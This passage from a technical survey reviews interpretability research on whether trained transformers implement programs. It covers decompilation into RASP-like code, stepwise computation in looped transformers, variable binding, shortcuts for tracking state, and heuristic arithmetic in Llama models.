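The trained model sorts differently from the one that Lindner and colleagues compiled with Tracr, which computes each token's final position. The trained model writes its answer one number at a time, and each number attends most strongly to the numbers slightly larger than itself. When sorting 10, 15, 4 and 9, for example, the model gives 10 the most attention after writing 9. An MLP then picks the number with the most attention. After 15, no larger number remains, so attention spreads out, which causes the MLP to end the list.

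### Which models can be decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. The tasks were 11 algorithmic problems, mostly from earlier studies of length generalization, and 17 regular languages. For each task, the table includes the model that generalized best. A model counts as generalizing if it reaches 90 per cent accuracy on lengths 101 to 150.

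| Tasks | Generalize | Decompiled | Do not generalize | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic problems | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Regular languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three failed problems are parity, addition and copying strings of two repeating symbols, the same three for which Zhou and colleagues found no simple RASP-L program. Some of the successes are less impressive than the totals suggest, since three of the nine programs for languages use no attention. One is a single constant, because its language contains only strings of 1s and so the same symbols may come next at every position.

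Models trained on the same task also differ in whether they can be decompiled. A two-layer model with one head per layer learned to copy unique tokens at every length and could be decompiled. A four-layer model with four heads per layer was perfect on the training lengths but scored zero on the longest inputs, and it could not be decompiled.

This contrast follows partly from the test, which requires a program to reproduce the original model's answers, including its mistakes, on inputs up to length 150. A short program is unlikely to reproduce erratic mistakes. Huang and colleagues checked this with six models that were nearly perfect up to length 50 but failed on longer inputs. When they compared program and model only up to length 50, three of the six became decompilable. Once constants replaced layer normalisation in the other three, their answers almost never matched the original models',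 even on inputs the originals answered correctly, so erratic answers on long inputs don't explain why these three couldn't be decompiled.

A second experiment weakens the contrast further. For each of the eight algorithmic problems on which models had generalized, Huang and colleagues trained ten models that differed only in their random seed. For five of the problems, the number of models they could decompile equalled the number that generalized. All ten models learned to copy strings in which no pair of neighbouring tokens repeats, but only seven were decompilable. For reversal, nine were decompilable although only eight generalized. For a task that interleaves three majority votes, two were decompilable although none generalized, so a short program can fit a model that fails on longer inputs. Generalization also depended heavily on the seed, and only one of the ten models trained on the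 counting task generalized.

For five languages, the trained model generalized but could not be decompiled, each time because no set of constants could replace layer normalisation. One is the language of brackets nested up to three deep. A short program for it exists, since the program for depth four works if its 4 is changed to a 3. The trained model may run that program in a form that relies on layer normalisation, or it may do something else, and the failed attempt doesn't show which. Another failure agrees better with theory, because C-RASP cannot express the task, which is to decide whether the last symbol other than 2 was a 0. The model still scored 100 per cent at all tested lengths, although Huang and colleagues note that they did not design a hard test set for this task.

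The results support the idea that ordinary training can find RASP-like programs, and often does when a model generalizes. But the models were small, were each trained on a single formal task, and used absolute position vectors, whereas most current language models encode positions by rotation. Huang and colleagues chose this setting because the theory of length generalization is most developed there, and they point out that many of the recovered programs don't use positions. They consider it unlikely that a whole language model could be reduced to a short program. They think it might contain short programs for particular tasks, mainly because real language models have induction heads.

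### Making the network a program from the start

Researchers can avoid the difficulties of decompilation by training only networks that translate directly into code. Friedman, Wettig and Chen did this in 2023 with networks they called Transformer Programs. Each head or MLP reads a few chosen variables and writes its result to its own coordinates, where nothing else can overwrite it. Training starts with soft choices of variables and gradually makes them discrete. Fixed rules then convert the network into a program. The method is limited in scope because the variables typically have to be categorical, with a fixed set of possible values.

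*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to ordinary numbers. In its Discrete Transformer, the residual stream is a list of numbers, and each new result is added to the end. An attention head can only copy one number from one position. A small MLP can only combine a few numbers, normally two. During training, a temperature falls from 10 to 0.1, which turns each weighted mixture into a choice of one item.

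To extract the program, Zhang and colleagues test whether each head either always copies from the same distance back or copies the largest or smallest number within a window. For each MLP, they record inputs and outputs and use symbolic regression, a search over formulas, to find an expression that fits. They then work backwards from the output, substituting these definitions until only input values remain.

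For a task that asks whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1, with $x$ the current bit and $y$ the previous one, the extracted program computes

$$v = 3.57\,(y - 0.41)(x - 0.41) - 0.61, \qquad \text{output} = -0.56\,v + 0.17\,x + 0.17\,y$$

Apart from rounding, this expands to $x + y - 2xy$, which is 0 when the bits are equal and 1 when they differ. The coefficients look arbitrary because nothing in training favours the simplest way of writing a formula.

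The Discrete Transformer yielded programs with an accuracy of 1.00 on 20 of the 24 tasks with whole-number answers. Two more programs had accuracies close to 1.00. The other two were for dividing by three, which reached 0.67, and for a physics task labelled "magnetic", which reached 0.02. MIPS, an earlier method for recurrent networks, solved 21 of the same 24 tasks. The Discrete Transformer also handles five tasks with continuous values, such as a moving average, which MIPS cannot handle.

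These scores somewhat overstate how well the method works, because Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rule they couldn't write with standard operators, such as recognising palindromes. The restrictions on attention also reduce expressive power. An ordinary head can average over a thousand positions at once, as the recovered majority program does, but a head restricted to copying one number cannot. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that tasks of this kind may need more layers as the input grows.

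A program recovered from a Discrete Transformer is also weaker evidence about ordinary transformers than one recovered from Huang and colleagues' models, because the Discrete Transformer's architecture permits little other than programs. It shows that training can find a program under that constraint.

### When more than one program fits

Zhang and colleagues deliberately produced different programs for the same task. A network that had to find the larger of two numbers normally computed $y + \text{ReLU}(x - y)$ in an MLP. After they removed the MLPs, it learned to point an attention head at the larger number and copy it. On a task that simulates a spring, with input $x_t$ and output $y_t$ at step $t$, the usual program was

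$$y_t = y_{t-1} - y_{t-2} + x_t$$

A network that could not see the two latest outputs learned $y_t = -y_{t-3} + x_t + x_{t-1}$. Substituting the recurrence $y_t = y_{t-1} - y_{t-2} + x_t$ into itself once gives the same formula, so no set of correct outputs could show which of the two a network uses.

Huang and colleagues saw a similar change while training one model to copy strings in which no pair of neighbouring tokens repeats. After 3,300 steps, the model added two scores, one for matching the current token and one for matching the token before it, so the position matching both scored highest. By the end of training, an MLP instead merged three neighbouring tokens into one variable with thousands of possible values, though accuracy had barely changed.

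A trained network can also fit several descriptions. Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that the same algorithm can correspond to several circuits in a network, and the same circuit to several algorithms. Decompilation narrows the range of descriptions because it starts from the network's weights, but the result still depends on how heavily the researcher prunes. Huang and colleagues varied the pruning penalty and found that for 10 of 21 models, all the programs that passed the 90 per cent threshold were identical. For 17 of the 21, every passing run kept either a subset or a superset of the published program's connections.

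A test by Sun and Toneva offers a way to choose between candidates by estimating whether two networks run the same program. It doesn't require identifying the program. The researcher first makes a variant of network A by changing components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. She then checks whether A's internal representations are closer to the variant's or to network B's, and does the same starting from B. If A and B run the same program, the variant should be closer only about half the time, and the score is close to 1. If the variant is always closer, the score is 0.

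Sun and Toneva tried this on their six hand-coded RASP solutions for recognising permutations, with 100 variants of each. Pairs of networks with the same solution scored high. Pairs with different solutions that both sort the list averaged 0.43, while a sorting solution paired with one that looks for duplicates scored 0.01. They also tried the test on pretrained language models completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two, which fits earlier findings that the families solve this task differently.

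A researcher with two candidate programs for a trained model could therefore build a transformer by hand for each and see which scores higher against the model. However, the score measures only how well a linear formula can translate each network's representations into the other's. A linear formula can turn the one-hot position vector in Lindner and colleagues' sorting model into the single number that the compressed version seems to use, but it can't turn the number back into the vector. So the test might classify the two as different programs, although a person reading them would probably say that both sort in the same way.

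## Finding out what trained looped transformers compute in each loop

Giannou and colleagues set the weights of their SUBLEQ machine by hand so that each pass through the layers executes one instruction. Training a looped transformer usually rewards only the final answer, so a trained model may use its passes differently. It could still perform one step of a program per pass, but it could also perform several, or form a rough answer early and improve it until it reaches a fixed point, a state that another pass leaves unchanged.

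A looped transformer that reaches a fixed point may still have executed a program. The subtraction layer changes 7 to 4, then to 1, then to −2, and every later pass leaves −2 unchanged. A researcher who examined only those later passes could not tell how the network reached −2.

### Gradient descent in linear regression

Early evidence that training can produce an iterative method came from linear regression. The prompt contains pairs of inputs $x$ and outputs $y = w \cdot x$, with $w$ hidden, and the model must predict the output for a new $x$. In *Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2023) looped a single GPT-2 layer with 0.79 million weights. This looped model matched a 12-layer model with 9.48 million weights and came close to least squares, the standard exact solution. Its predictions also stayed stable for more passes than it had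 in training, as long as the prompt was fed into the state again before every pass.

These results fit gradient descent, but they would fit any method that converges to the least-squares solution. Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?*, proved something more specific about a looped model with linear attention, which has no softmax. With normally distributed data and most of the weights fixed in advance, the best remaining weights make each pass compute

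$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{1}{n} A X (X^\top w - y)$$

where the columns of $X$ are the $n$ example inputs. This is a step of gradient descent with the gradient multiplied by a matrix $A$, which speeds up convergence.

The fixed weights largely determine the form of the update. Training sets only $A$ and a vector $u$, and when $u$ is zero, every choice of $A$ gives an update of this form. The theorem also requires very long prompts, with more than a million examples for two passes and two-dimensional inputs. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) points out that a single gradient step achieves a lower error than Gatmiry and colleagues could guarantee, and proves a stronger result in which two or more passes beat one. In Ott's master's thesis *Context Collapse* (2025), the best $A$ for two passes and two dimensions also rotates the gradient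 when the prompt has 15 or more examples, so even the optimum is not plain gradient descent.

### Following a path one hop at a time

Steps are easier to identify when each has one correct value. *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) gave looped transformers the edges of a 16-node cycle in shuffled order, a start node and a number of hops. In one example, the walk starts at 3 and continues to 11, 6, 2 and 9, so the answer for four hops is 9. Training rewarded only the output of the last layer after the last pass, so the model got no direct training signal to visit 11, 6 and 2 on the way.

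The main model runs a block of four layers eight times. At a learning rate of 0.001, it learned to answer questions of 1 to 15 hops in all five training runs, while an ordinary 32-layer transformer with eight times as many weights failed in all five. The ordinary transformer succeeded in four of five runs at a lower learning rate, so looping made training less sensitive to the learning rate.

Sesodia and colleagues then trained linear probes to find each node of the walk at each layer. They counted a node as readable if the probe's accuracy was at least 0.5 higher than that of a probe trained on shuffled labels. The table shows the results for eight-hop questions.

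| Layers in the block | Passes | Runs probed | When the nodes became readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 3 | about one hop per pass in two runs, finishing by pass 12; hops 2 to 7 never readable in the third |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | about one hop per pass, with a slow first hop and later two hops in one pass |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | several hops per pass, finishing in pass 4 |

On the cycle, twelve hops forward lead to the same node as four hops back. In the looped model with 16 passes, the probes found all twelve nodes on the forward route and none of the intermediate nodes on the backward route, so this model did not take the shorter route either. By contrast, in one successful run of the ordinary transformer on four-hop questions, no nodes were readable in the first 25 layers, and all four became readable between layers 26 and 30.

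To test whether the looped model uses these states, Sesodia and colleagues replaced them with states from a donor run on the same cycle with a different start node. In three of five runs of the eight-pass model, copying after the second pass produced the donor's answer to a six-hop question in at least 97 per cent of cases. In a fourth run, copying worked reliably only after the sixth pass. In the fifth, which made many errors anyway, it never worked in more than 70 per cent of cases.

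The remaining passes therefore depend on the copied state, but they may not continue from the node the probe found there, because the donor's state could also contain its start node or an answer it had already worked out. A stricter test uses a donor with a different cycle. If the state holds only the current node, the model should follow its own edges from that node, as a hand-built machine would continue its own program from a copied program counter. The model did this in at most 19 per cent of cases in one run, and no more often than chance in the other four.

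### The number of passes in training sets the speed

The pace of one hop per pass may simply be the slowest that training allowed. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, trained looped transformers to track a few objects through a series of rearrangements and give the current order at every position. The positions became correct from left to right, and the solved part grew by a constant number of positions per pass. For four objects, that number depended on how many passes the model had in training for an input of length $n$:

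| Passes in training | Positions solved per pass |
|---|---|
| $2n$ | 0.51 |
| $n$ | 1.00 |
| $n/2$ | 2.00 |
| $n/4$ | 4.00 |

Across 23 models, the speed was almost exactly proportional to $n$ divided by the number of passes. Parity is an exception. Models solve at least one position per pass however many passes they have, probably because combining two bits is easy. The rule also fits the walks on the cycle. The model with 16 passes had to answer questions of up to 15 hops, so it had barely more than one pass per hop if it always walked forward.

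Zhang and colleagues also explain why two common tests fail to detect this kind of progress. One skips a pass to see whether accuracy falls, and the other checks whether successive passes do the same thing. Once the network reaches a fixed point, skipping a pass changes nothing and successive passes are identical, whatever the network did earlier. The first test can then seem to show that the network doesn't work in steps, and the second that it repeats the same step as a program would. In 50 trained models with enough solved examples to test, skipping one pass never made a correct answer wrong, although the models varied widely in how well they handled longer inputs.

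Their own measure is the convergence time, the first pass after which the output at a position no longer changes. If it stays constant as inputs get longer, the model uses a shortcut. If it grows with the logarithm of the length, the model may be combining results in pairs, and if it grows in proportion to the length, the model works through the input in order. As a check, they trained a model that had access to token $i$ only from pass $i$ onwards, and the convergence time grew by exactly one pass per token.

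They confirmed the result by patching. Replacing the state at one position damaged only the later positions that the model had not yet solved. The boundary between damaged and undamaged positions moved at the speed they had already measured.

### The same weights can take steps of different sizes

The number of steps per pass can vary even within one model. Wu, Hu and Zhang (*Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, 2026) trained a two-layer block to follow a path for eight steps in eight passes and read out its prediction after each pass. The prediction advanced mainly one node per pass on some inputs and mainly two on others, but in both cases it reached the same answer and stayed there. In a model with only six passes, the prediction advanced unevenly.

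To find out what determines how many nodes a pass advances, Wu and colleagues froze the six-pass model and trained a small linear layer that alters the state before one extra pass. The layer processes each token separately, so it cannot follow an edge itself. One version made the extra pass advance by one node in 99.6 per cent of cases, and another made it advance by two in 98.2 per cent. The weights were fixed, so the state entering the block determines how far the pass advances.

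Much of that choice depends on which positions the attention heads attend to. When Wu and colleagues copied only the second layer's attention patterns from a two-node run into a one-node run, the share of two-node answers rose from 0.1 to 65.9 per cent, averaged over three models.

The program counter has a similar role in an interpreter, but the steps in the trained model were not reliable enough to build programs from. Three one-node steps in a row reached the right node only 56.3 per cent of the time. The steps that the added layer could produce also depended on how the model was trained. In models rewarded for the right node after every pass, the layer produced one-node steps in all cases but two-node steps in only 13.2 per cent. In models rewarded only for the final answer, it produced one-node steps in 66.5 per cent of cases and two-node steps in 50.5 per cent.

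### Computing a result without keeping it

In *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained something close to an interpreter. Each input contains the rule table of a machine with four to eight states, followed by up to 32 symbols for the machine to read. The model has to give the machine's state and output after each symbol.

The result for symbol $k$ first became correct at pass $k$. Training encouraged this schedule because an input of $k$ symbols received $k$ passes, and the causal mask makes the model process the first $k$ symbols of a longer input the same way. But no training signal specified how the model should represent the machine's state or carry it forward.

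Zhou and colleagues tested this by pairing inputs that had the same machine and the same symbols after position 8, but different symbols before it. They copied the vector at position 8, after pass 8, from one run into the other. In each of ten models, this should change the later results for 237 pairs. In every one of those pairs, all 24 remaining states and outputs matched those of the run the vector came from. The vector cannot contain the later answers, because the causal mask prevents it from using later symbols. The model must have computed those answers from the copied state, which makes this much stronger evidence for stepwise execution than the patches on the cycle task.

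But these models soon lose the results they compute. Accuracy on the last symbol fell from 100 per cent after pass 32 to 61 per cent after pass 33 and 22 per cent after pass 64. Training had rewarded only the result for the last symbol, at the last pass. When training instead rewarded the result for one randomly chosen symbol, 99.8 per cent of the final results were still correct after pass 64.

Even a result that lasts may not be ready for use when it first appears. In the models with 99.8 per cent retention, Zhou and colleagues froze each position's vector at the pass where its answer became readable. Accuracy on the last symbol fell from 100 to 4.1 per cent, but freezing each vector two passes later restored it to 99.8 per cent. Later positions evidently need something the vector acquires after its answer is readable, perhaps information about timing or order, since these models have no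 position codes. In the SUBLEQ machine, by contrast, a memory cell is ready for use as soon as it is written and keeps its value until the next write.

### Large looped language models

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) studied the language models Huginn, Ouro, Parcae and a version of Llama with an added loop. It compared each layer's state on 256 school maths problems with its state after 128 passes. Huginn, Parcae and the looped Llama settled quickly, while Ouro kept drifting. In the models that settled, each layer has its own fixed point, so the residual stream repeats the same cycle on every pass.

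The layers have distinct roles within this cycle. Ordinary language models usually mix information between tokens in some layers, build representations useful for classifying text around the middle, and refine their prediction of the next token towards the end. Each pass of Ouro or Parcae goes through stages similar to those of a whole comparable network without a loop. The looped Llama repeats only the middle stages, because it has separate layers before and after the loop. Huginn's mixing pattern, by contrast, doesn't match that of any ordinary model that Blayney and colleagues know of.

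The layers of the SUBLEQ machine also have fixed roles, but they fetch from column 5 on one pass and column 6 on the next, so the attention pattern changes as the program runs. Once a looped language model has settled, each layer's attention pattern hardly changes between passes, which is hard to reconcile with a fetch-and-execute cycle. The model could still carry out separate steps in the first few passes, before it settles.

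In 2025 Lu and colleagues looked for such steps in Huginn using the logit lens, which applies a model's output layer to its intermediate states, and found little evidence of them. Sesodia and colleagues suggest that this may be partly due to the method. In their own models, the logit lens revealed the walk's intermediate nodes in only one run for each number of passes, whereas probes found them in most runs. Ordinary text also makes the search harder because it has no known correct value for each step.

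A large looped model can be trained to do one step of a task per pass. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Ouro to delete the leftmost neighbouring pair of antonyms from a list of words, up to four times. When training rewarded the correct deletion after every pass, the model made one deletion per pass. When training rewarded only the requested answer after the fourth pass, the model already got 255 of 256 answers correct by the end of the third pass.

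### How to tell steps from convergence

Finding out what a trained looped transformer computes in each loop requires a task in which every intermediate value is known and the number of steps can vary. It also requires several training runs, because runs of the same model can differ completely. On one task Zhang and colleagues used, with 60 possible arrangements of five objects, only 8 of 22 runs learned to chain the rearrangements.

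1. Record when each intermediate value becomes readable and when the answer stops changing, on problems of increasing length. In stepwise execution, the values appear in order and the convergence time grows with the number of steps. Probes can miss values, though. The 16-pass model whose middle hops never became readable still answered 99 per cent of the eight-hop questions. A fixed number of passes also limits the convergence time, so a serial method can look like a shortcut on long inputs.

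2. Patch a state before the model settles, and work out beforehand what a correct continuation would produce. The donor's state should not be able to contain the final answer already. A patch can also fail because the model repairs it. When Zhang and colleagues transplanted states into one model, 99 per cent of the positions went back to their original answers, while another model kept nearly all the transplanted ones.

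3. Give the model more passes on the same problem. If it works in steps and ran out of passes, the remaining positions should become correct in order. On inputs of 32 rearrangements of four objects, models trained with about 8 passes rose from 69 per cent accuracy at 8 passes to 97 per cent at 16. A method that gradually refines its answer would also improve, so the order matters more than the average. Too many passes can do harm, and the same models fell to 78 per cent at 48. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, saw both effects in models that combine stored facts. Extra passes let the models follow longer chains than in training, but too many made the predictions worse. Such a drop is not evidence against steps, so each result should be checked at the pass where it first becomes readable.

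4. Skip or freeze passes while the model is still working. After it has settled, skipping a pass is harmless whatever the method. Before that, freezing a state may ruin the answer even in a model that works in steps, as it did in the rule-table models, so the researcher should repeat the test with the freeze a few passes later. The number of useful passes also depends on the problem. *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (2026), which traces the influence of training examples on each pass separately, finds that this influence lasts for more passes on hard problems than on easy ones.

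## Comparing the constructions with models that learned to predict program results

The SUBLEQ machine reads and writes its memory by address, keeps a program counter, executes one instruction per pass and does exact arithmetic. Researchers have mostly looked for these abilities separately, in models trained on tasks where every intermediate value is known. The evidence that trained models learn them is strongest for memory lookup and weakest for the program counter.

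### Looking up a variable

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer from scratch on programs like this one:

```
d = 3
e = d
b = 8
q = b
z = q
#z:
```

The last line is a question about the value of z. To answer it, the model has to follow three assignments, or hops, from z to q, q to b and b to 8, and ignore d and e. The real programs had 16 assignments before the question. The relevant chain was one to four hops long, and other chains ran alongside it or branched off it.

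In early experiments with simpler programs, models learned to answer without following the chain, for example by picking the number that belonged to the longest chain. Wu and colleagues therefore generated programs with several long chains each. Their model has 12 layers, a residual stream of 512 dimensions and 37.8 million weights. After training on 450,000 programs, it answered more than 99.9 per cent of new programs correctly.

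The model learned in three phases. For the first 800 training steps, it learned only that the answer is a digit, and was right about 12 per cent of the time. Accuracy then jumped to 56 per cent because the model had learned to answer with the number on line 1, or with the number on line 2 if that line had one. These two crude rules work fairly often because long chains tend to start near the top of the program. A second jump began at about step 14,000 and took accuracy to 99 per cent. Five more runs with different random seeds went through the same phases.

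To find out how the final model works, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of the chain, say from 8 to 5, ran the model again, and patched vectors from that run into the original run, one position and layer at a time.

In the example, where the answer is on line 3, the 8 moves from its own token to the b in `q = b`, then to the q in `z = q`, then to the z in the question, and finally to the colon, where the model gives its answer. Most of this happens in layers 6 to 11. Patching individual attention heads showed which ones move the number. One head in layer 8 takes part in both the second and third hops, so the model doesn't have a separate mechanism for every hop.

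Wu and colleagues found 10 directions in the residual stream that carry the number and 26 that carry the variable's name, which correspond to the content and address of a memory cell. Swapping only the number directions between two programs gave the expected answer in 92 per cent of cases, and swapping only the name directions did so in 87 per cent. The SUBLEQ machine also keeps addresses and contents apart, but its coordinates are labelled, whereas Wu and colleagues had to search for the directions.

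They also trained probes to read the values of all variables from the vector at the end of each line. The best probe got 31 per cent of the assigned values right and only 9 per cent of complete program states. These results aren't evidence against addressable memory, because the same probe would fail on the SUBLEQ machine, where no single column holds all of the memory.

The trained model keeps a rule it learned early in training. When the answer is on line 1, its first layers move the number directly to the colon without following the chain. The lookup mechanism overrides this rule only when the answer is on another line. The line-2 rule faded during training.

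The difference shows up on programs of unusual length. Accuracy stays high for programs of 2 to 25 lines if the answer is on line 2 or later, but if it is on line 1, accuracy drops sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. A model with near-perfect test scores can therefore contain both a general mechanism and a brittle one, and a researcher who studied only programs with the answer on line 1 would have found the brittle one.

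The lookup mechanism isn't fully understood. The model handles chains of up to 13 hops when the answer is not on the first two lines, although it was trained on chains of at most four. But it has only 12 layers, and each layer can move the number once, so the number can't pass through every variable in a 13-hop chain. Patching also traces the number only partway along four-hop chains. One possible explanation is that later lines shorten the chain first, so that z already points to b before the 8 arrives. Wu and colleagues' interventions don't establish whether this happens.

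These interventions also test only how the model reads a binding, not whether it could track a variable that changes, as b does in the subtraction program. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) divides tasks into four classes of difficulty. Tasks in which stored values never change are in the easiest class, tasks that overwrite a value with a given new one are in the second, and tracking five objects through arbitrary rearrangements is in the hardest.

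### Reaching the final state in fewer steps

An ordinary transformer that performed one rearrangement per layer would need as many layers as there are rearrangements. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied how transformers get by with fewer. An automaton has a finite set of states and a rule $\delta$ that gives the next state from the current one and the next input:

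$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t)$$

Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its number of layers grows more slowly than the number of inputs.

Suppose three objects start in the order ABC, and the inputs are four moves: swap the first two, swap the last two, swap the first two, swap the last two. The order becomes BAC, then BCA, then CBA, then CAB.

A network can combine the moves before it applies them. Swapping the first two objects and then the last two always sends the first object to the end. The third and fourth moves do the same. The network can combine the moves in each pair at the same time, then combine the two results in a second round into "send the first object to the end twice", which turns ABC into CAB. This takes two rounds instead of four, and a hundred moves take seven. The network can find the final order without using the orders BAC and CBA.

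Liu and colleagues prove that this works for every automaton, with a depth that grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs, but the width of the residual stream grows with the number of states. A memory of eight 4-bit numbers has $2^{32}$ possible states, or about 4 billion, so the method cannot replace an interpreter in this general form.

Some automata have even shallower solutions, such as a walker on a row of cells who can move left or right but not past either end. A network can find the walker's position by looking up the last time the walker was at an end and adding up the moves since then. Liu and colleagues prove that two layers are enough, however long the row. In a trained model, they found attention heads that pick out when the walker was at the left or right end, as their construction does.

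Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2-like models with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 inputs. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs reached more than 99 per cent accuracy, although training was unstable. These models must have used shortcuts, because 16 layers can't perform 100 steps one at a time. The researchers could interpret only a few simple models and don't claim that the rest use the shortcuts in their proofs.

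A shortcut can be exact in theory, but the trained ones were fragile. On parity, accuracy fell when the share of 1s differed from the share in training, which suggests that the models counted the 1s, like the models that Shaw and colleagues trained. Accuracy also fell sharply on longer sequences. A recurrent network, which processes one input at a time by design, stayed perfect in both tests, as did a transformer that wrote out each state as text and whose attention favoured recent tokens.

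### Two ways of tracking rearrangements

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked inside models to find out which method they use. They trained models from two families, GPT-2 and Pythia, to give the order of three or five objects after each of 100 rearrangements. Most experiments started from Pythia-160M, a small language model already trained to predict ordinary text.

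Their main test used two runs that differed only in the first move, and therefore in the final order. After a chosen layer of the second run, they replaced the vectors at the first few positions with those from the first run. If the model then gave the first run's answer, the answer still depended on something stored at those positions. If it didn't, the information about the first move had already moved to later positions.

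If the model applies one move per layer, the information advances by one position per layer. If it combines moves in pairs, the distance doubles with each layer, so for eight moves the replaced stretch has to cover two positions after the first layer, four after the second and all eight after the third.

The trained models showed the doubling pattern. The number of positions at which probes could read the correct order also grew roughly exponentially with depth. Li and colleagues found no evidence that any model worked through the moves one at a time. Pythia-160M couldn't have done so for most of the sequence, because it has only 12 layers.

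Some of the models added a first step, in which they computed the parity of the whole rearrangement, or whether it amounts to an even or an odd number of swaps. From ABC, an even number of swaps can lead only to ABC, BCA or CAB, so parity rules out half of the six possible orders. Heads in the early layers of these models attended to the moves with odd parity. The models then combined the rest of the information in pairs.

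Patching confirms that the two parts are separate. Replacing a long enough stretch in the middle layers gives the right order except for its parity, because the parity information has already reached the last position.

Both kinds of model were accurate on sequences up to roughly the training length and failed abruptly beyond it. The models without the parity step generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than those with it. In the models with the parity step, parity stayed correct on sequences where the full order was already wrong, so the weak part was the pairwise combination.

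Changing only the order of the training examples could change which method a model learned. GPT-2 models were split about evenly between the two methods. Pythia models tended to use pairs alone if they had first been trained on ordinary text, and to add the parity step if they had not. Li and colleagues could also steer models toward using parity by first training them to predict only the parity.

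Li and colleagues caution that a model could produce these patterns without using exactly the algorithm that predicts them. They also trained their models on rearrangements, so the results don't show that a language model uses the same methods when it reads code. Still, the construction closest to what they found is a network that combines an automaton's transitions in pairs, not an interpreter that fetches one instruction after another. Looped transformers can run a pass for every step, and some learn to take one step per pass.

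### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied much larger models: Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion weights, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. None had extra training in arithmetic. The prompts were short calculations such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers small enough that each was a single token.

When Llama 3 8B solves an arithmetic problem with two numbers, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position. From layer 16 onwards, the MLPs at that position produce the answer. About 200 hidden units per layer, or 1.5 per cent, are enough to keep most of the model's performance on these problems.

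Nikankin and colleagues plotted when each of these units is active and found that 91 per cent follow a simple rule. One unit in layer 24 is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and other units respond to remainders, patterns of digits or the size of one of the numbers. Each rule slightly raises the scores of many possible answers, and the correct answer scores highest because it fits the most rules. For instance, the rules "between 150 and 180", "ends in 8" and "leaves 2 when divided by 3" each fit many numbers, but only 158 fits all three.

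To test this, they switched off all the units for one kind of rule. Accuracy fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. They also switched off units matched to each individual problem. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 of these units per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

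The SUBLEQ machine's adder also consists of range tests, but its ranges follow from the definition of binary addition, so together they give the right answer for every input. The rules in Llama overlap, leave gaps and sometimes don't apply where they should. When Llama 3 8B got a problem wrong, enough rules matched the problem, but they added less to the correct answer's score.

The number format may matter, because adding column by column requires separate digits and these models receive 226 as one token. Nikankin and colleagues say that models with one token per digit might work differently. They also chose the types of rule by inspecting the units themselves, so they could have missed a rule that no person would think of.

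In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights use the same units for a calculation written as plain arithmetic, Python code or a word problem. The most important units overlapped across the three formats. The models kept most of their performance when the researchers replaced the activity of all other MLP units in the later layers with averages, but removing the shared units ruined performance.

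Llama 3 8B still did better in some formats than in others, correctly answering 97 per cent of the multiplications in Python, 75 per cent as plain symbols and 65 per cent as word problems. When the model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, Naganna and colleagues copied the shared units' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of the failed additions and subtractions, and 80 to 85 per cent of the multiplications.

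They conclude that such failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from a different circuit. The transfer is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the copied units are in the layers that write the answer. Copying their activity may simply copy the answer, so that the failed run only has to output a number that another run calculated.

The problem may be how the numbers reach these units. Naganna and colleagues report that Mamidanna and colleagues found in 2025 that a small set of attention connections delivers the numbers to the last position in simple prompts but is not enough for word problems or code.

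*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) found much less sharing in 13 models. It compared the top 1 per cent of units for numeric problems with the top 1 per cent for the same problems in English. On average, 14.5 per cent of the units in either set were in both. Median accuracy fell from 87.4 per cent on the numeric problems to 36.4 per cent on the English ones, and models with more overlap did better in English. So the narrow rules seem to carry over to Python in small Llama models, but not to every way of stating a calculation.

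### Models trained on code and execution traces

A machine needs a program counter when the next instruction may be somewhere other than the next line. The variable programs above have no jumps, the rearrangements are listed in the order they apply, and each calculation is a single operation. A model can do all these tasks without a counter, so the studies can't show whether training produces one.

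Meta's Code World Model (CWM) learned from records of Python programs as they ran. *Debugging code world models* (2026) reports that each entry in these records gives the line that the program executes and the state of its variables, with two dots for any variable that has not changed.

This is close to the hand-built traces. The line in the text marks the program's current position, as a program counter would. The two dots mean that the current value is in an earlier entry, so the model has to find the latest entry that gives it. But a correct trace doesn't show how the network finds that value or chooses the next line. It could use an exact lookup or a collection of rules like those for arithmetic.

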